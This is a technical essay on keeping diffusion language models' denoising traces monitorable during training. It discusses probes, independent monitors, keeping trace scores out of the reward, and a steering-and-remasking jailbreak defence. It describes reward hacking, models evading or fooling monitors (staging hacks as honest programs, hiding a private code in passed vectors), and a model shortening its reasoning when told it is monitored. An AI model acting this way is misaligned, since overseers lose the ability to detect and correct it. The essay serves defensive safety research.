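*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a probe can predict a model's answer without detecting any earlier decision, because just before the model writes the answer, its hidden state has to contain whatever is needed to produce it. In the paper's autoregressive runs, a probe predicted the final answer no better than chance 16 tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. To distinguish an earlier decision from preparation to write an answer, the paper trains the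 same kind of probe on two targets, the next candidate answer the model mentions and the answer it finally gives.

This remedy is hard to apply to a masked model whose sampler never reopens a position. The first value committed at the answer position is also the final one, so the two targets are identical there. They differ only if the program contains another candidate elsewhere, for example in a comment. DiffusionGemma would provide more cases where the targets differ, since it often drafts a value and later replaces it.

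Probes are also less accurate on exact values. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, linear probes identified a masked word's part of speech about 60% of the time at the end of the run, but the exact token only 15.5% of the time. Part of the gap arises because a third of the test tokens had never occurred in the probe's training data. It should therefore be easier to predict whether a run will end in a hack than to predict the number it will return.

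But such a probe could succeed just by detecting difficult problems, which the model hacks more often. The experimenter can rule this out by testing the probe on hacking and honest runs of the same problem. The experimenter also has to train a new probe for each model, because training can move the hidden states away from what an old probe learned to detect. Even then, a failed probe would not show that the decision is absent.

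### A monitor that never enters training

The last diagnostic is to score the finished model with a monitor that was not used to train it. The developer must also keep this monitor out of data filtering and checkpoint selection, or its score becomes another optimization target. One candidate is a probe that does not use the commitment order, like the one Liu and colleagues built for LLaDA, but the developer would have to retrain it on labelled hacks.

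If the new monitor still rates run B as suspicious while the trained monitor's score has fallen to 0.18, that is strong evidence of evasion. If both scores fall, the behaviour may have improved, or the evasion may work on both monitors. The second explanation is plausible because the judges Wong and colleagues kept out of training also lost accuracy. Those judges read the same answers as the judge used in training, so a monitor that uses different evidence might do better, but nobody has tested this on a diffusion model.

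### How many runs the experiment needs

Within each run, the 128 programs that Zhou and Tao examined all came from the same trained weights, so they measure that run's behaviour precisely but provide little information about what another random seed would have produced. Seeds made a large difference in that study, so a comparison between arms has to use the number of runs as its sample size, not the number of programs.

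Suppose hacking takes over in all n runs of one arm and in none of the n runs of another. If the arms did not differ, every way of choosing which n of the 2n runs end in hacking would be equally likely. Two of those ways give a complete split, one in each direction, so the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test is

p = 2 / C(2n, n)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n runs from 2n.

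| Runs per arm | p if the split is complete | p if one run in the better arm also hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2/70 = 0.029 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 2/252 = 0.008 | 0.048 |

With three runs per arm, a comparison can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, even if there is a complete split, with every run in one arm scoring higher than every run in the other. Four runs per arm are enough for a single comparison, but only if the split is complete. This design compares at least four penalised or retrained arms with a control, and dividing the threshold by four gives 0.0125. A complete split needs five runs per arm to meet that threshold.

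Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. Wong and colleagues saw hacking drop from ten runs in ten to six in ten with easier problems, but that difference has a p-value of 0.087. An arm with few runs can also miss a useful penalty. If a trace penalty prevented hacking in half of all runs, an arm of four runs would have no hacking only one time in 16.

The experimenter should decide in advance how to count a run that collapses. A collapse is one of the three outcomes, so it belongs in the results even if a new run replaces it, as one did in Zhou and Tao's study. Zhou and Tao kept no intermediate checkpoints and logged only the rescaled penalties, so they could not reconstruct how the raw scores changed during training. Saving the raw scores and a sample of full traces at regular intervals would avoid this.

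Their ten runs took about 200 hours of computation on A100 chips. At the same rate, seven arms with five runs each would take about 700 hours. Training a diffusion model could take more or less computation per run, and resampling would add to the total.

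## Training practices that keep the denoising trace informative

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers of diffusion models must choose training practices without knowing how easily a model learns to produce a misleading trace. An obvious precaution is to run a trajectory monitor on the traces but not use its scores for anything that changes the model. Most of the evidence about this precaution comes from chain of thought, where AI companies have several times accidentally let the reward depend on the reasoning.

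### Keeping trace scores out of training

A trace score can affect the weights through the reward, the selection of training samples or the choice of checkpoint. If a developer keeps trace scores out of all three, training no longer directly favors traces that look harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, similarly recommends in its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that, all else being equal, developers should not train chains of thought to "look nice". The brief does not mention diffusion models, and a version for them would have to cover commitment order, revisions and intermediate predictions as well as text.

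Indirect training pressure on the trace is harder to prevent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that if human raters see the reasoning, their preferences about it can influence a reward model that isn't given the reasoning. They also warn about developers using a monitor to find and close loopholes in training tasks. Suppose a set of coding tasks has ten loopholes and a trajectory monitor reveals seven. Closing those seven is sensible, but any hack in the next run will then use one of the three that the monitor misses, so the monitor won't flag it.

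The public DiffusionGemma software can stream intermediate drafts, and a company that showed them to users might also feel pressure to train away embarrassing early guesses. The Forum declines to recommend publishing chains of thought for a similar reason.

Even a reward based only on the finished output can change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. In its review of OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning, Redwood Research considers it very plausible that this spillover matters more than the small amount of grading did. It says the same of fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs, which can pass on reasoning that was already hard to monitor.

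Spillover could be stronger in a diffusion model, since the network predicts the finished text at every denoising step. If a penalty on the output teaches the model not to write the comment "value taken from the test", the comment will probably become rarer in the drafts too. The drafts and the output can still differ, as they did when DiffusionGemma used a 3 and later replaced it with "Gold". How far output penalties spread into a denoising trace is still unknown.

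### How chains of thought reached the reward by accident

Because of a technical error, Anthropic exposed the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4 was also trained this way, apparently because it was unclear whether avoiding such training was a priority.

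Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the 8% error. The probability that none of the 100 contains any reasoning is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. But if only 0.01% of inputs are affected, the same inspection misses the error 99% of the time. Redwood therefore also suggests an automated test that changes only the chain of thought in an episode and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, it depends on the reasoning.

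The test would also work for a diffusion model. A developer could shuffle the commit steps in the log, keeping the finished text and the number of steps the same, and recalculate the reward. The test would not detect a filter or a choice of checkpoint, because those act outside the reward function.

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later built a system that automatically detects when graders can read the chain of thought, scanned its past training runs and found that this had happened in some of them. A stated policy is therefore weaker evidence than a check of what the reward function received. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. For a diffusion model, the results of the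 shuffling test would belong in that documentation.

### Whether a trace monitor should enter the reward

Keeping the monitor out of training may remove the only signal that could discourage hacking when a developer knows that a model hacks but has no way to close the loophole. Wong and colleagues reduced hacking on two tasks with improved monitors and easier problems. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B resist evasion but made GLM 5.1 worse.

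Korbak and colleagues raise a broader objection to firm commitments. Process supervision, which rewards individual reasoning steps, might lead models to reason more safely, and a developer who refuses to train on the chain of thought gives up that possible benefit. Korbak and colleagues would accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment. The Forum's brief allows the same exception.

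Redwood Research argues that developers will rely on safety measurements to decide when to pause, and that training on those measurements makes them misleading. Zhou and Tao's commitment score became misleading in this way. Nobody knows how much of this training is safe. Redwood notes that frontier companies train at such a large scale that even a tiny fraction of their training could exceed the total used in most experiments on obfuscation.

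For diffusion models, the case for keeping the trace monitor out of the reward currently looks stronger than the case for including it. Wong and colleagues' monitors used answers and activations, so their successes do not show that training on commitment order is safe. A developer can put an output monitor in the reward and reserve the trace for audits. Leaving the trace out of the reward probably loses little, since no published study has shown that commitment order separates hacked programs from honest ones.

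A reserved monitor loses its independence if the developer keeps retraining until the model passes. Suppose every run of a training setup ends in hidden hacking, and the audit misses it 10% of the time. A developer who tries a new random seed after each failure has a 52% chance of getting a pass within seven attempts. After a failed audit, the developer should therefore change the tasks or the reward, not just run the training again.

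A developer may also be able to reward informative reasoning without a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage based on the mutual information between a model's reasoning Z and its output Y:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

This measures how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. At least some of the damage that training against a monitor does to chains of thought therefore seems repairable.

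The objective needs to change before it can work on a denoising trace, because a complete trace ends with the finished text, so H(Y | Z) is already zero. A developer could compute it from only the first half of the steps, but this would reward the model for settling its output early. The trace might also become informative in a way people cannot read. For instance, a model could commit the final full stop first whenever it was about to hack.

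### Rewarding checked outcomes

A developer can reduce the need for a monitor by designing the reward so that hacks don't earn it. In the coding example, the developer can base the reward on hidden tests, which a program with copied results fails. The developer then has to write new tests for evaluation, because tests used in training no longer provide an independent check. Wong and colleagues stress that better monitoring does not replace careful design of the training tasks.

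Many tasks have no reliable check, and those that do may have unnoticed loopholes. Wong and colleagues expect hacks in real training to be more varied and harder to identify than those in their own tasks.

Correct outcomes do not guarantee a readable trace either. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work in which models drifted from legible English when the reward depended only on outcomes. If the reward covers only the finished program, it does not favor any particular link between the program and the order in which the model generated it.

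### Fixing the order or keeping it near a reference

Keeping the commit rule fixed prevents the developer from accidentally training an unmasking policy to delay incriminating tokens, but it gives up any accuracy that a trained policy would add. The protection is also incomplete, because the usual rules choose which tokens to commit based on the predictor's confidences, which training can change.

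A sampling rule that ignores confidence would close this gap, because training cannot change an order that always runs from left to right or is drawn at random before the run. But such an order contains no information about the model, since it is the same whether the model copied a result or calculated it. Commitment order is informative because it depends on the model's confidences, which is also why training can alter it. If the rule ignores confidence, a monitor would have to read the predictions at open positions instead.

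A developer could also let the order change but penalise its divergence from a reference, such as the order before training:

J = E[R(τ)] − β · E[ Σ_t KL( π(A_t | x^(t)) ‖ π_ref(A_t | x^(t)) ) ]

However, this preserves the old order whether or not it was informative. With LLaDA-8B, a strong penalty would keep the model committing many answers before its reasoning, even where reasoning first would give better answers.

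The penalty can also encourage staging. Suppose the original model almost never hacks and commits the returned value late in 90% of runs on some problem. After training, the model hacks every time. If it always commits the copied value early, its divergence on this choice is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. If it always commits the value late, the divergence is only ln(1/0.9) = 0.11. With β at 0.1, committing late earns about 0.22 more reward. This assumes that the original model would commit the value late equally often on the hack's canvases. If so, the penalty encourages the model to make its hacks look like honest programs, even though no monitor is involved.

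### Limiting what passes between steps

In a model with self-conditioning, the developer can restrict the vectors to a few tokens per position so that a monitor can read everything the next step receives. Ablations on DiffusionGemma suggest that this reduces accuracy only slightly, although a limit of one token also requires slower sampling. LLaDA and Dream don't need this limit because they pass only the canvas from one step to the next.

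The restriction makes the channel visible, but at 18 bits per token, 256 positions can still carry about 4,600 bits per step, which is more than enough for a private code. The developer should probably apply the limit throughout training, since a model that has learned to use the discarded probabilities may perform worse without them.

Slower sampling is a version of what OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model run at low reasoning effort and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. DiffusionGemma would need extra denoising steps, which would reduce the speed that is the main reason to use a diffusion model.

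The Frontier Model Forum recommends architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, at least until interpretability methods provide similar insight. Developers may have a commercial incentive to do the opposite. According to *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI), OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can think for longer before they produce each token of visible reasoning. The change seems to make the models more capable but may make their reasoning less transparent.

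### Logging full traces

Detailed logs let a developer apply a new monitor to old runs and find out when a trace began to change. The developer can also search them for leaks afterwards, as OpenAI did. The size of the logs depends mainly on how many probabilities the developer keeps.

A coding run by Wong and colleagues had 400 updates with 256 outputs each, or about 102,000 outputs. If each output filled one DiffusionGemma canvas in 12 steps, storing the complete distributions at two bytes per probability would take about 165 terabytes. Storing only the eight most probable tokens at each position, with six bytes for each token and its probability, would take about 15 gigabytes. The smaller log is practical to keep, but it would miss any information the model carried in less probable tokens.

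For LLaDA, the developer could save only the canvases and recalculate the predictions later, because only the canvas passes from one step to the next. This requires the exact weights that generated the trace, so it works only for outputs from saved checkpoints. For DiffusionGemma, the developer would also have to save the self-conditioning vectors or enough information to reconstruct them.

Logging does not prevent traces from becoming misleading, and it can make this more likely, because a developer can easily use a large archive of scored traces to select the next round's training data. The developer should therefore keep the monitor's scores separate from the archive that supplies training data.

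### Repeating the tests at each checkpoint

The diagnostics in the previous section are most useful if developers repeat them during training. OpenAI similarly evaluates the monitorability of chain of thought during training and before deployment, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has also released datasets and code for its tests and added results to the system cards of earlier models, including o3 and GPT-5.

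Results from one model can quickly become outdated. Financial Express reports in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* that OpenAI measured how often its models could alter their visible reasoning when instructed to. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told it was being monitored.

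OpenAI's earlier work found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale used then. But *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), also from OpenAI, links reinforcement learning and model-generated training data to models having greater control over their chain of thought, and some architecture changes to better reasoning without one. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

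The developer should track how well a denoising-trace monitor separates hacks from honest outputs, rather than how suspicious the outputs look on average. A precise estimate requires enough hacks. If a sample of 128 programs contains 13 hacks, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.95. If 64 of the 128 are hacks, the interval narrows to about 0.72 to 0.88. When a checkpoint rarely hacks, the developer may therefore need prompts that provoke hacking, but these might produce different traces from those in ordinary use.

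Korbak and colleagues suggest returning to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability declines. This is safer than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest suspicion score, because it favours models whose misbehaviour the monitor can detect. But a developer who uses the same test to choose many checkpoints ends up selecting models that pass it, whether or not they are monitorable, and needs to replace it with an independent test.

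### Acting on the monitor during generation

A monitor can also influence an output without changing the model's weights. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) developed a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model produce harmful text. They found that harmful content tends to persist once LLaDA has committed it. In successful jailbreaks, 80% of risky tokens still looked risky in the model's hidden states 32 steps later, and 72% did after 96 steps.

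At each step, the method averages the hidden states of the committed positions and calculates a score s_t for how closely the result resembles the states produced by harmful prompts. It converts the score into a strength between 0 and 1, using a threshold a and a transition width b:

g_t = min(1, max(0, (s_t − a)/b))

The method then shifts the hidden states at open positions towards those typical of a refusal:

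h_i ← h_i + g_t · c · v

Here v is the direction that separates refusals from harmful answers, and c is a fixed scale. At the start of a run, when the canvas has no committed tokens, the method calculates the score from the masked positions instead.

After the first block of 32 tokens, a classifier with about 4,000 parameters estimates whether the response is unsafe. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the sampler masks the block and 80% of the prompt, then generates those positions again while the steering continues. Masking the prompt weakens the wording that made the attack work.

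The table shows the share of attacks on the JailbreakBench prompts that succeeded, averaged over two automated judges. The prefix attack adds a fixed adversarial text to the prompt, PAP rewrites the request, and DIJA surrounds masked positions with harmful text for the model to complete.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Steering and remasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Prefix | 32.7% | 0.7% |
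| LLaDA-8B | PAP | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| LLaDA-8B | DIJA | 85.5% | 63.4% |
| Dream-7B | Prefix | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Dream-7B | PAP | 19.8% | 15.8% |
| Dream-7B | DIJA | 35.8% | 36.0% |

The defence was very effective against the prefix attack on LLaDA, but most DIJA attacks still succeeded, and the defence helped little on Dream. DiffuGuard, an earlier defence that also changes the remasking, raised the average attack success rate on Dream from 18.5% to 42.2%, so remasking can do harm if it doesn't suit the model.

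The classifier uses hidden states as input, so these results do not show that commitment order would be a good trigger. A coding model also could not work properly if a false alarm removed 80% of its instructions. It would need a milder version that reopens only the suspicious part of the program.

Using a monitor this way leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not train the model to evade the monitor unless the developer later trains on the outputs. Suppose a coding model writes honest programs in 40% of runs, hacks that the monitor flags in 50%, and hacks that it misses in 10%. The sampler discards each flagged run and draws again until a program passes. Users then receive 80% honest programs and 20% hacks that the monitor missed.

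Only 20% of the delivered programs are hacks, down from 60% originally, and the developer can still see that the monitor flags half of all first attempts. If the developer fine-tunes the model on the delivered programs and it reproduces them exactly, it will hack in 20% of runs and the monitor will flag none. Hacks that evade the monitor will then be twice as common on the first attempt, and the developer will no longer get a warning from those attempts. To avoid this, the developer can leave the delivered programs out of training or select them with hidden tests that do not depend on the monitor.
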